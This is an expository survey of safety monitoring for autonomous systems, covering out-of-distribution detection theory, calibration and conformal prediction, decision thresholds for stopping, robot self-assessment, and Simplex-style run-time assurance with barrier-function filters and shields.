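Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether an algorithm that receives only familiar data can get as close as desired to the best possible detector, given enough of those data. If a share *α* of future inputs is novel, the overall error is:

*R* = (1 − *α*)*R*_in + *αR*_out

*R*_in is the error on familiar inputs and *R*_out is the error on novel ones. Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can succeed for every possible pair of familiar and novel distributions.

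When familiar and novel inputs look the same, whether a detector should accept them depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose that 10 per cent of familiar images and 10 per cent of novel ones are identical grey blurs, and that *α* is the share of all inputs that are novel. A detector that accepts the blurs has an error of 0.1*α*, and one that rejects them has an error of 0.1(1 − *α*). If 1 per cent of inputs are novel, accepting is far better, with an error of 0.1 per cent against 9.9 per cent. If 90 per cent are novel, rejecting is better. The training data contain no novel inputs, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which case applies.

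Removing the overlap does not always help. Fang and colleagues showed that detectors based on a standard type of neural network can then succeed only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but so many are possible that the result offers little practical reassurance. The theory is more encouraging for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to AUROC and again advised against expecting one detector to work everywhere. The benchmark table is consistent with that advice, since no single detector wins throughout.

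Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the problem becomes solvable under fairly natural assumptions. If every novel input lies more than some distance *τ* from all familiar ones, a detector can accept anything within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill the familiar region. This result relies on a looser definition of learnability than Fang and colleagues', one that lets the amount of data needed depend on the distribution. They also proved that even under this definition, a lack of overlap between novel and familiar inputs is not enough without a minimum distance.

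This reply explains why detectors do well on plants and textures. It helps less with a close relative of a known class, which may lie closer to the training data than any useful threshold *τ*. Developers also have to choose *τ* and a way of measuring distance before they have seen the novel inputs.

### Is novelty the right thing to measure?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores do not measure novelty. Softmax and energy scores reflect how well the input fits the known classes, and Mahalanobis distance shows whether its features are unusual. Training a network to separate cats from trucks and aeroplanes does not require it to learn what separates cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues showed such a network pictures of dogs, Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than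 the 0.5 of random guessing. Conversely, a familiar photograph that contains several objects can have an uncertain label without being novel.

The obvious remedies all had limits. Training a network to be uncertain on a set of outliers helped with most new kinds of object, but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 per cent. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for objects similar to the examples in it. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as novel but not hamsters and mice. Measuring epistemic uncertainty became less useful as the familiar data grew, because the network became more certain about how to separate the known classes. Larger models did better, but even with the largest one tested, no detector using its features could reduce the error on a difficult set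 to 5 per cent.

The best reply is that an indirect measure can still be useful. If the scores had no connection with novelty, the rate of misses on plants could not be so low. Vision-language models also weaken the argument about features, because their training covers far more than the known classes. The 6 per cent result shows that their features can separate even very similar objects, but it depended on knowing the objects' names. The problem of things that nobody thought to list therefore remains.

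A second objection is that a monitor should detect the model's mistakes, whether or not the input is new. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls an input *out-of-model-scope* if the model gets it wrong. When the researchers brightened a set of test images by a factor of two, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 to 80 per cent. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every mistake it caught.

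They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each image. In at least half of the tests with new kinds of object, it missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. The ranking of six real detectors also changed when the researchers scored them on catching errors instead of novelty. The researchers got a modest improvement by using only the training images that the classifier got right to define which inputs a monitor treats as safe. This raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent.

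This objection is convincing where developers have labelled data, because they can count the errors. They have no such data for unknown situations, so a monitor's measured ability to catch errors is no more certain to carry over to those situations than its ability to catch novelty. When the object is of a new kind, catching novelty and catching errors are also largely the same task, because a classifier that has no class for the object cannot label it correctly. Some errors also matter more than others. Sinha and colleagues note that a drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away is less likely to crash than one that misses a nearby tree.

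Some developers look for a more direct sign that the model may not handle an input reliably. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) also uses the term "out-of-model-scope", but for an input that does not activate the internal features on which the model's prediction relies. The monitor then discards the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the output has a high confidence score. It could therefore catch an image that passes checks on operating limits and on the output, but it would not catch a road that activates the same features as a runway.

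## How confident is confident enough to act

After a monitor discards unreliable predictions, the system still has to decide whether to act on the rest. A car might estimate a 99 per cent chance that the road ahead is clear. Whether that is high enough depends on how often such estimates are right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### What a confidence figure means

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the predictions it makes with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. The most common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Engineers group predictions of similar confidence into bins, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin *b* by its share of the predictions:

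ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a classifier makes 800 predictions with 95 per cent confidence and gets 90 per cent of them right. It makes another 200 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 70 per cent right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues explain in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) that the choice of bins affects the result, especially when the test set is small. A low ECE also does not make a forecast useful. If one pedestrian in ten steps into the road, a system that always gives a 10 per cent chance has an ECE of zero, but it cannot tell one pedestrian from another. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, also depends on how well the system tells them apart, and lower is better. This system scores 0.09. One that picks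 out a fifth of the pedestrians, correctly gives them a 50 per cent chance and gives the rest zero scores 0.05.

Neural networks are often overconfident. The simplest correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the classifier's logits, or raw scores, by a number *T* that developers choose using held-out data. For the earlier image with logits of 10, 4 and 3, a *T* of 2 lowers the confidence from 99.7 to 92.6 per cent. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier still makes the same mistakes.

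### Why calibration decays

A temperature chosen on familiar data corrects overconfidence on that data, but it contains no information about how the model behaves in other conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) showed this with models that interpret images of the Earth's surface, by fitting the temperature on clear images and then adding cloud. For one model under heavy cloud, the ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it, so the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed at about 40 percentage points.

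An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained models whose probabilities the system averages. On a familiar picture of a deer, three models might give "deer" 98, 97 and 96 per cent, for an average of 97. On a picture of a kangaroo, they might give "deer" 98, 30 and 10 per cent, for an average of 46. The disagreement lowers the confidence even though one model is almost certain. But the models usually learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake.

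*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a large 2019 study in which ensembles stayed better calibrated under shift than models corrected after training. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this more widely, with 420 models, eight tasks and real shifts such as a different hospital scanner or photographs from another region. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models, and models that started from a foundation model were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. In *Beyond Accuracy*, ensembles helped but still left large errors.

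Roschewitz and colleagues also improved the calibration of single models under shift on all eight tasks by adding pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used to set the temperature. The added set was only about a tenth the size of the original. Calibration on familiar images sometimes got worse. The textures probably push the temperature up and make the model less confident about everything, which helps if the model is overconfident but does harm if it is not. In ensembles, where averaging already lowers confidence, the added textures often made calibration worse.

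### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* does not require the model's confidence to be calibrated. It gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and uses the model's past errors to decide how large the set must be. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the standard version, which has four steps:

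1. Developers set aside *n* labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. They give each case a score that is higher the worse the model did, such as one minus the probability it gave the correct answer.
3. They choose a target error rate *α*, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, the system keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

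With 999 cases and a target error of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, because 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900. If that score is 0.85, the system keeps every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15 per cent. If the model gives "car" 95 per cent, the set contains only "car". If it gives "car" 50 per cent, "lorry" 35 per cent and "bicycle" 10 per cent, the set contains "car" and "lorry".

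The guarantee is that the set contains the true answer *Y* with at least the chosen probability:

P(*Y* is in the set) ≥ 1 − *α*

The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, but only if the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) defines this as meaning that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900. A bad model needs larger sets to achieve this.

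The guarantee is also an average over the choice of calibration cases and the new inputs. With 999 independent calibration cases, the true coverage of any one system will usually be between 88 and 92 per cent. More seriously, the average can hide a group of inputs on which the system nearly always fails. If 90 per cent of a car's driving is by day, sets that contain the truth 99 per cent of the time by day and 9 per cent at night still achieve 90 per cent overall. Developers can set separate thresholds for day and night, but they have to think of the groups first. Zhou and colleagues note that exact coverage for every possible input is generally impossible without strong assumptions or uselessly large sets.

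### When the new case is different

The guarantee does not hold in a new situation, because the new case is not exchangeable with the old ones. A classifier with no label for kangaroos cannot produce a set that contains the right answer for one, and if it gives "deer" a probability of 92 per cent, the set will contain only "deer".

When conditions change, the loss in a statistical guarantee can be bounded if the size of the change can be bounded. Let *ρ* be the total-variation distance between old and new conditions, which is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between them. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for software that decides when to stop searching for a better solution, that the guarantee falls from 1 − *α* to no less than 1 − *α* − *ρ*. If one input in 20 is now of a new kind, *ρ* is at most 0.05, and a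 90 per cent guarantee becomes 85 per cent. That figure is an average over all inputs, so the system could still be wrong on every input of the new kind.

One response is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), this restores the guarantee under covariate shift if developers know how much more or less common each input has become. Developers usually have to estimate that change. If an input is unlike anything in the calibration data, there are no similar cases to weight more heavily.

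*Adaptive conformal inference* changes the error level as the system runs. If err is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is the step size, the update is:

new *α* = current *α* + *γ*(target *α* − err)

With a target error rate of 0.10 and a step of 0.02, each miss lowers *α* by 0.018, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises *α* by 0.002. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run error rate at 10 per cent. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the method for robot safety, notes that this long-run guarantee holds without any assumption about where the data come from.

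The adaptive method worked well in two recent tests on software. *Green SARC* (2026), which describes a system for controlling the running costs of AI agents, calibrated prediction limits on short conversations and applied them to long ones. Fixed limits covered 98.8 per cent of cases instead of the intended 90, so the system rejected work needlessly. Adaptive limits covered 90.0 per cent. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) tracked performance scores for AI agents around the release of a new version. The adaptive intervals widened by 35 per cent within six hours and settled again over 48 hours. In quiet periods they were 8 per cent wider than fixed ones.

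Six hours may be fast enough for a performance chart, but a car may have only seconds. In the example above, a car that started with an *α* of 0.10 could miss six times in a row before its sets grew to include every answer. The car also has to learn the correct answer after each prediction, which is possible for the path of a nearby vehicle but not for an object it passes and never identifies. The long-run guarantee is also weak on its own, because a useless method could meet it by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much extra prediction error the requirement causes, and describes alternatives that detect a change and recalibrate but do not guarantee coverage on every sequence of data. *WATCH* (2025) describes a method that adapts to mild shifts and raises an alarm for harmful ones.

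Other methods use data from the new conditions before the system relies on its predictions there. Zhou and colleagues train a second model on a small labelled sample to predict where the first will fail, and the system then gives larger prediction sets for those inputs. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own guesses instead of new labels. This method reduced the loss of coverage on standard image datasets, but it also made the prediction sets larger. It seems least suitable for a new kind of object, where the model's guesses are wrong.

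A system can even cause the shift itself. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) considers a machine that keeps more distance from others because its predictions of them are uncertain. The others react to the extra distance, so the data used to set the safety margin no longer describe how they behave. Binny's method recalibrates repeatedly and converges under certain conditions. The method in *When Environments Shift* (2026) instead widens the margins in advance to allow for differences between the real surroundings and a learned model of them. In simulation, it maintained its guaranteed coverage under a range of shifts.

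### The stop-or-go threshold

Suppose the car is deciding whether to continue or stop. Let *p* be the probability that continuing is safe, *c* the cost of a stop, and *L* the cost of continuing when it should have stopped. The expected cost of continuing is (1 − *p*)*L*, so the car should continue only if:

(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, which means *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

For example, if the penalty is 1 for stopping (*c*) and 1,000 for wrongly continuing (*L*), the threshold is 0.999. A car that is 99 per cent sure it is safe to continue should still stop, because continuing has an expected penalty of 10, compared with 1 for stopping. This calculation penalises every stop, including necessary ones. If only needless stops are penalised, the threshold is *L*/(*L* + *c*), or 0.999001, which makes no practical difference here.

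The threshold depends just as much on the loss from stopping. In a fast motorway lane, that loss might be 100 because of the traffic behind, which would make the threshold 90 per cent. The car that was 99 per cent sure should then continue.

A threshold of 0.999 works only if the few predictions near it are well calibrated. If the car states 99.9 per cent confidence but is right only 98 per cent of the time, each decision to continue has an expected loss of 20. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, developers need about 3,000 independent predictions at the stated confidence level, with no errors. If a wrong decision meant a loss of a million, they would need about three million. Conformal prediction also needs many cases. A target error of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 calibration cases, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the largest score.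 If one input in 20 is later of a new kind, the guarantee falls from 99.9 to 94.9 per cent, far below what the decision requires.

*Selective prediction* means acting only on sufficiently confident predictions. In the ECE example, the classifier made 140 errors in 1,000 predictions, or 14 per cent. If it answered only the 800 cases with 95 per cent confidence, its error rate would fall to 10 per cent. Language models that decline to answer apply the same idea. Selective prediction works only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is separate from calibration. With two classes, temperature scaling changes every confidence figure but never their order, so it cannot help the system choose which cases to leave out.

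Inputs can also become less informative without looking strange. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* distinguishes this from the shifts most calibration studies cover, where the input looks different but still contains the answer. When mud covers half a camera lens, the visible half of the road may look ordinary, but the system should still become less confident.

### When to look again

Often the car can also wait, or take another look. The value of doing so is the difference between two expected costs:

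value of looking = cost of the best choice now − expected cost of the best choice after looking

With the original costs of 1 and 1,000, the best choice for the car that is 99 per cent sure is to stop, at a cost of 1. Suppose a second sensor would detect 98 per cent of hazards and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of clear roads. If the sensor reported a clear road, the probability of safety would rise to 99.98 per cent and the car could continue. If it reported a hazard, the car would stop. Using the second sensor lowers the expected cost to about 0.22, so it is worth using if the delay costs less than 0.78.

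Now suppose the second sensor detects only 80 per cent of hazards. A clear report would raise the probability to 99.8 per cent, which is still below the threshold. The car would stop whatever the sensor reported, so using it would not help. In this example, a sensor has to detect more than about 90 per cent of hazards to be useful. A second picture from the same dirty camera is unlikely to reach that level, because it will probably repeat the first picture's error.

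Statisticians call this quantity the *expected value of sample information*. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) use it to define when a robot has learned enough from its human supervisor, which is when one more response is no longer expected to change what the robot does.

Waiting also uses up time the system could use to act, as Uber's one-second check before emergency braking did in Tempe. Where possible, the car should slow down while it checks, so that the delay is less dangerous.

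### When the probabilities are unknown

The threshold rule needs a value for *p*, and in a new situation the system may not have a good one. Suppose it was right in 3,998 of 4,000 comparable cases. The best estimate of *p* is 0.9995, which makes the expected loss from continuing 0.5, so the car should continue. But a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9982 to 0.9999. At the lower end, the expected loss from continuing is 1.8, so a cautious rule that uses the worst plausible value would stop the car.

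Expected cost is the better rule when the probabilities rest on plenty of relevant data. A company with a large fleet makes the same kind of decision many times, so its average cost will be close to the expected cost, and a fleet that always assumed the worst would stop constantly for little benefit. The argument for worst-case rules is strongest when the data do not cover the situation, because a single value for *p* would then present a guess as a measurement. But a worst-case rule that counts every conceivable outcome is useless, because a collision is always possible and the car would never move.

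Prediction sets offer a compromise, in which the system considers the worst case only among the answers in the set. In this illustration, the car has seen something lying on the road, and the table gives the cost of each action:

| Action | Plastic bag | Cardboard box | Concrete block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Slow down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the set contains only the bag, the car continues. If it contains the bag and the box, the car slows down, because that has the lowest worst-case cost. If it also contains the block, the car stops. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that choosing the action with the lowest worst-case cost is the best strategy for a decision-maker who knows only the set and its coverage and wants the best result they can secure with a given probability. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty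 Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) adds that, if the developers choose the sets with the costs in mind, such a decision-maker loses nothing by using a set instead of the full probabilities.

That aim does not account for how bad the remaining cases are. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a prediction set does not measure risk. Suppose the car slows down for "bag or box", but in 10 per cent of such cases the object is a concrete block. The average loss from slowing down is then about 30, compared with 1 for stopping. With 99.9 per cent coverage, the average loss from slowing down would be about 0.8, so it would be better than stopping. Developers who use worst-case rules therefore still have to set the coverage according to the possible loss.

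### Predicting success at a whole task

A system may judge one prediction at a time, but a delivery can need hundreds of correct decisions, and small risks add up. If a task has 20 steps and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of success, the task succeeds only 82 per cent of the time. Some systems therefore estimate their chance of completing a task before they begin.

Aitken, Israelsen, Ahmed and others have developed one method since 2016, called *factorized machine self-confidence*. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide self-confidence into five factors: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning algorithm, the accuracy of the model of the world, how well the task matches what the user wants, and past experience. To assess the outcome, the robot simulates the task many times and compares the results with a minimum acceptable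 score. If *G* is the average amount by which results exceed that score, counting results below it as zero, and *S* is the average shortfall calculated in the same way, the simplest form is:

self-confidence = (*G* − *S*)/(*G* + *S*)

This measure runs from −1 to 1. A robot with equal chances of finishing 25 points above the minimum or 5 points below it has a *G* of 12.5 and an *S* of 2.5, which gives 0.67. But a robot with a 99 per cent chance of gaining about 2.5 points and a 1 per cent chance of losing 50 also gets 0.67. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that one number can hide such differences and suggest calculating several.

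The simulations also use the robot's own model of the world. If the model contains no craters, the robot will never fall into one in simulation. The factor for model accuracy should account for this, but Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations only for the outcome and the planning algorithm. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), which partly addresses this problem, the robot compares what happens with what it predicted and repeats the self-assessment when the difference is large. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* reports tests of this approach on simulated and real robots whose surroundings did not match their prior knowledge.

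Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, studied whether such reports help people. They asked 155 online participants to guide a simulated robot to a goal past craters and debris. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive itself or abort the task. For some participants, the robot reported its confidence before some tasks, on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", based on 100 simulations. Others got random reports, and everyone also did tasks without reports.

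Genuine reports led to significantly fewer failures than no reports, but participants also aborted more tasks. Aborting was sometimes the right choice. Participants lost five bonus points for a failure and three for an abort, so by the threshold rule they should have aborted if the chance of success was below 1 − 3/5, or 40 per cent. Worryingly, they tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so a badly calibrated robot could lead its operator to make bad decisions as well as making them itself.

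### Learning from approval and from failure

Competence-aware planning learns how much independence a robot should have in each situation. Basich and colleagues simulated a delivery robot on a campus with crossings and doors. It could leave an action to a person, ask for approval first, act under supervision or act alone. It learned from approvals, refusals and interventions, and needed permission before trying a new level of independence. The table gives the share of actions at each level when the robot repeated one delivery:

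| Level | Attempt 0 | Attempt 25 | Attempt 100 | Attempt 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Under supervision | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Approval first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Left to a person | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

The robot needed about 275 human responses to reach almost the best possible choice of levels on its route. With random deliveries across the campus, it needed about 375.

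However, the robot learns what its supervisor will allow. Basich and colleagues define competence as the most efficient level of independence given the supervisor's responses, so a supervisor who misjudges the robot will teach it the wrong limits. The robot can also lack the concepts to understand a correct response. In one of their examples, a robot can push doors open but not pull them, and cannot tell the two kinds apart, so correct approvals and refusals look random to it. It should still settle on a low level of independence, which is safe but wastes its ability to open half the doors.

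Introspective perception means looking for the causes of failure in the sensor data. *Introspective Perception* (2016) introduced the idea of training a second model to predict from raw images when a vision system will fail, and argued that this works better than using the vision system's own uncertainty. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues used the idea to plan routes in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), with a robot that judged distance using two cameras. During training, a separate depth camera showed where those distances were wrong, and a network learned which parts of an image tend to cause such errors. Two more networks predicted whether the errors would make the robot fail, and the robot used the prediction only if both agreed. It then updated its estimate of the risk on each stretch of the route and planned around the riskiest stretches.

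Rabiee and colleagues compared this with a planner that only recorded where the robot had failed before. All the test areas were new to the robot:

| Test | Tasks | Completed with introspective perception | Completed with failure records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, real robot | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Floor of a building, real robot | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated town | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The advantage is plausible, because the other planner has to fail somewhere before it can learn to avoid the place. But the real-robot tests are small, and the results differed by only three tasks in the maze and four on the building floor. In the simulated town, the predictor recognised just over 70 per cent of failures. It mostly erred on causes that looked very different from those in its training data, so it is more reliable in a new place with familiar hazards than when the hazard itself is new.

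Recent work applies self-assessment to *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) cites success rates of only 30 to 60 per cent on tasks outside these models' training. It trains a predictor on whether whole attempts succeeded, arguing that calibrating confidence in each movement is not enough, and this gave substantially better warnings of failure. *VLAConf* (2026) measures how well the current attempt matches successful demonstrations, then uses real outcomes to turn that score into a probability. *CalVLA* (2026) trains the robot model's own confidence on task outcomes. The trained confidence distinguished failures from successes better than several alternatives, but the robot completed fewer tasks on average, and the study did not settle whether the method beats a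 much simpler one.

*Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) measures a robot model's competence directly, by running it several times from the same saved point in a simulation and calculating the share of attempts that succeed. The researchers trained a predictor on 5,055 such examples to recognise when the robot needs help. A few attempts can show where the robot is clearly struggling, but they cannot establish that its chance of success is near 0.999. Even after ten successes in ten attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

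A robot can also use a written description of itself. In *iAm.md* (2026), an AI agent wrote control software for a simulated robot that had to pick up a can and put it on a sofa. With a document describing the robot, the agent completed the task in 50.4 minutes. Without it, all 19 grasps failed and the agent reached its 110-minute limit without completing the task. Even with the document, only four of ten grasps succeeded, but the agent turned the failures into checks that the software reused when the request changed.

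## Safety monitors that take over from the main controller

A robot that misjudges its own abilities can still be safe if another program can overrule it in time. Engineers call this *run-time assurance*. A main controller, which may be a neural network, a complicated program or a person, proposes an action. A safety mechanism passes the action on, adjusts it or replaces it. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that developers can verify the safety mechanism separately, without repeating the work each time they update the main controller.

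### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. A decision module switches between the main controller, which is capable but too complex to verify, and a safety controller, which performs less well but is simple enough to verify.

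Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but can't be verified, and the other, bubble sort, is slow but has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the fast program returns a correct list before a deadline, the system uses it. Otherwise the system uses bubble sort, so the output is always correct, however badly the fast program performs.

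A vehicle can rarely check a command in this way, because there is no quick test of whether turning left is "correct". Sha's solution is to check whether the safety controller could still keep the vehicle safe after the command. If so, the decision module allows the command, even if it is a poor one. In Sha's real example, the Boeing 777, the sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years.

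A second complex controller would provide less protection than a simple one. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of Sha's article of the same name, Foo explains that reliability depends less on having different versions of the software than on having a simple, reliable core. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt this core, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the safety guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module run in every control cycle.

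### Recoverable states

A car that is two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 mph has not crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that break no safety rule now from *recoverable states*, from which the safety controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The safety controller must take over while the system is still in a recoverable state, because after that it can no longer keep the system safe.

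Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a car is driving at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its safety controller takes 0.5 seconds to apply the brakes and then slows the car by 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is:

15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres

If a car needs 30 metres to stop, a safety monitor that waits until an obstacle is 30 metres away may take over too late. A monitor that checks the distance ten times a second lets the car travel 1.5 metres between checks at 15 metres per second. If the obstacle is 31 metres away at one check, the monitor won't take over, and by the next check the car will be 29.5 metres away and unable to stop in time. The monitor must therefore take over at any distance below 31.5 metres.

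Even that figure holds only if the car's speed is constant. If the main controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car could be going slightly faster by the next check, which raises the threshold to about 32.6 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general technique of shrinking the set of recoverable states by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the time between checks.

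The recoverable states depend on the safety controller as well as the vehicle. If the safety controller could brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the car would need 52.5 metres to stop, and the monitor would intervene much earlier. A weak safety controller therefore restricts the main controller even on trips when nothing goes wrong. Some machines cannot stop, so their designers need another safe state. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling for aeroplanes and safe orbits for spacecraft.

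The decision module also needs a rule for switching back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module can return control to the main controller once the robot is safe and stable. If a module returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, the system may switch rapidly between controllers, like the drone near its wind limit. A *latched* design avoids this by keeping the safety controller in charge until a separate release condition is met.

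### Looking ahead

For a car approaching a wall, a short formula gives the recoverable states. For a machine with many moving parts, calculating them in advance may be impractical. The monitor can instead test each proposed action by simulation:

1. It predicts the state that the action would lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates the safety controller's manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.
3. It allows the action if the simulated path breaks no safety rule and ends in a state known to be safe.
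4. Otherwise, it starts the safety manoeuvre.

This method adapts easily to new obstacles because the monitor only has to add them to the simulation. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a decision module that stores a sequence of commands. Designs of this kind can use an unverified program to plan the safety manoeuvre. If the program fails to find a new safe path, the system follows the last one that passed the check. Developers then have to verify the checker but not the planner.

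A *reachability check* calculates every state the system could reach, given limits on disturbances such as wind or a slippery road, whereas a single simulation covers only one possible future. If the car's braking could be anywhere between 4 and 6 metres per second squared, its stopping distance would be between about 26 and 36 metres, so the monitor must plan for 36. Exact calculations are often too difficult, so the software uses a simpler shape that is certain to contain all the reachable states. That shape usually also contains states the system can't reach, which can make the monitor intervene too soon.

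### Adjusting an action

Switching to full braking is abrupt. A *control barrier function* lets the monitor make the smallest change that keeps the system safe. For the car, the function can be the spare distance *h*. If *g* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *b* the maximum braking, and the delay is ignored for simplicity, then:

*h* = *g* − *v*²/(2*b*)

The car is recoverable as long as *h* is not negative. The filter permits only actions that satisfy:

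d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The spare distance may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. For this car, the rule limits acceleration to at most *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1). The filter selects the permitted acceleration closest to the one the main controller requested. The table shows the limits at 15 metres per second, with maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, for two illustrative values of *α*. A negative limit means the car must brake at least that hard.

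| Distance to obstacle | Limit with *α* = 0.5 | Limit with *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.3 m/s² | No practical limit |
| 40 m | −2.1 m/s² | No practical limit |
| 30 m | −3.8 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 25 m | −4.6 m/s² | −3.3 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter slows the car early and gently when *α* is small, and intervenes later and brakes more sharply when *α* is large. If the main controller is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing.

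Hobbs and colleagues compared switches and barrier filters in simulation on a similar problem. The filters intervened more smoothly but were slightly more cautious. The hard part is finding a large set of states in which a safe action always exists. If developers choose the barrier function badly, the system may reach a state where no available action satisfies the filter's rule, so the filter needs a backup controller.

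### Shields for learned policies

In reinforcement learning, software learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by trying actions and receiving rewards. Developers can discourage dangerous actions by penalising them, but this does not guarantee safety, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the right penalty is difficult to set. A *shield* instead blocks or replaces unsafe actions. It can work during training, so a real robot does not have to crash to learn.

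Training a robot with a shield can also produce a policy that is dangerous without the shield. If the shield silently replaces "accelerate" with "brake" whenever the robot approaches a wall, the robot may learn that choosing to accelerate there is harmless. How best to include shields in training was an open research question when Hobbs and colleagues wrote.

The methods differ mainly in what developers need to know beforehand:

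| Method | What developers need | What it guarantees if their assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a precalculated set | The recoverable states of the safety controller | The system stays within that set |
| Look-ahead simulation | An accurate model, a safety manoeuvre and a safe final state | A safe manoeuvre is always available |
| Reachability check | The same, plus limits on disturbances | The manoeuvre works for every disturbance within those limits |
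| Control barrier function | A set in which a safe action always exists, and a model of how actions affect it | The system stays within the set, with the smallest possible change to each action |
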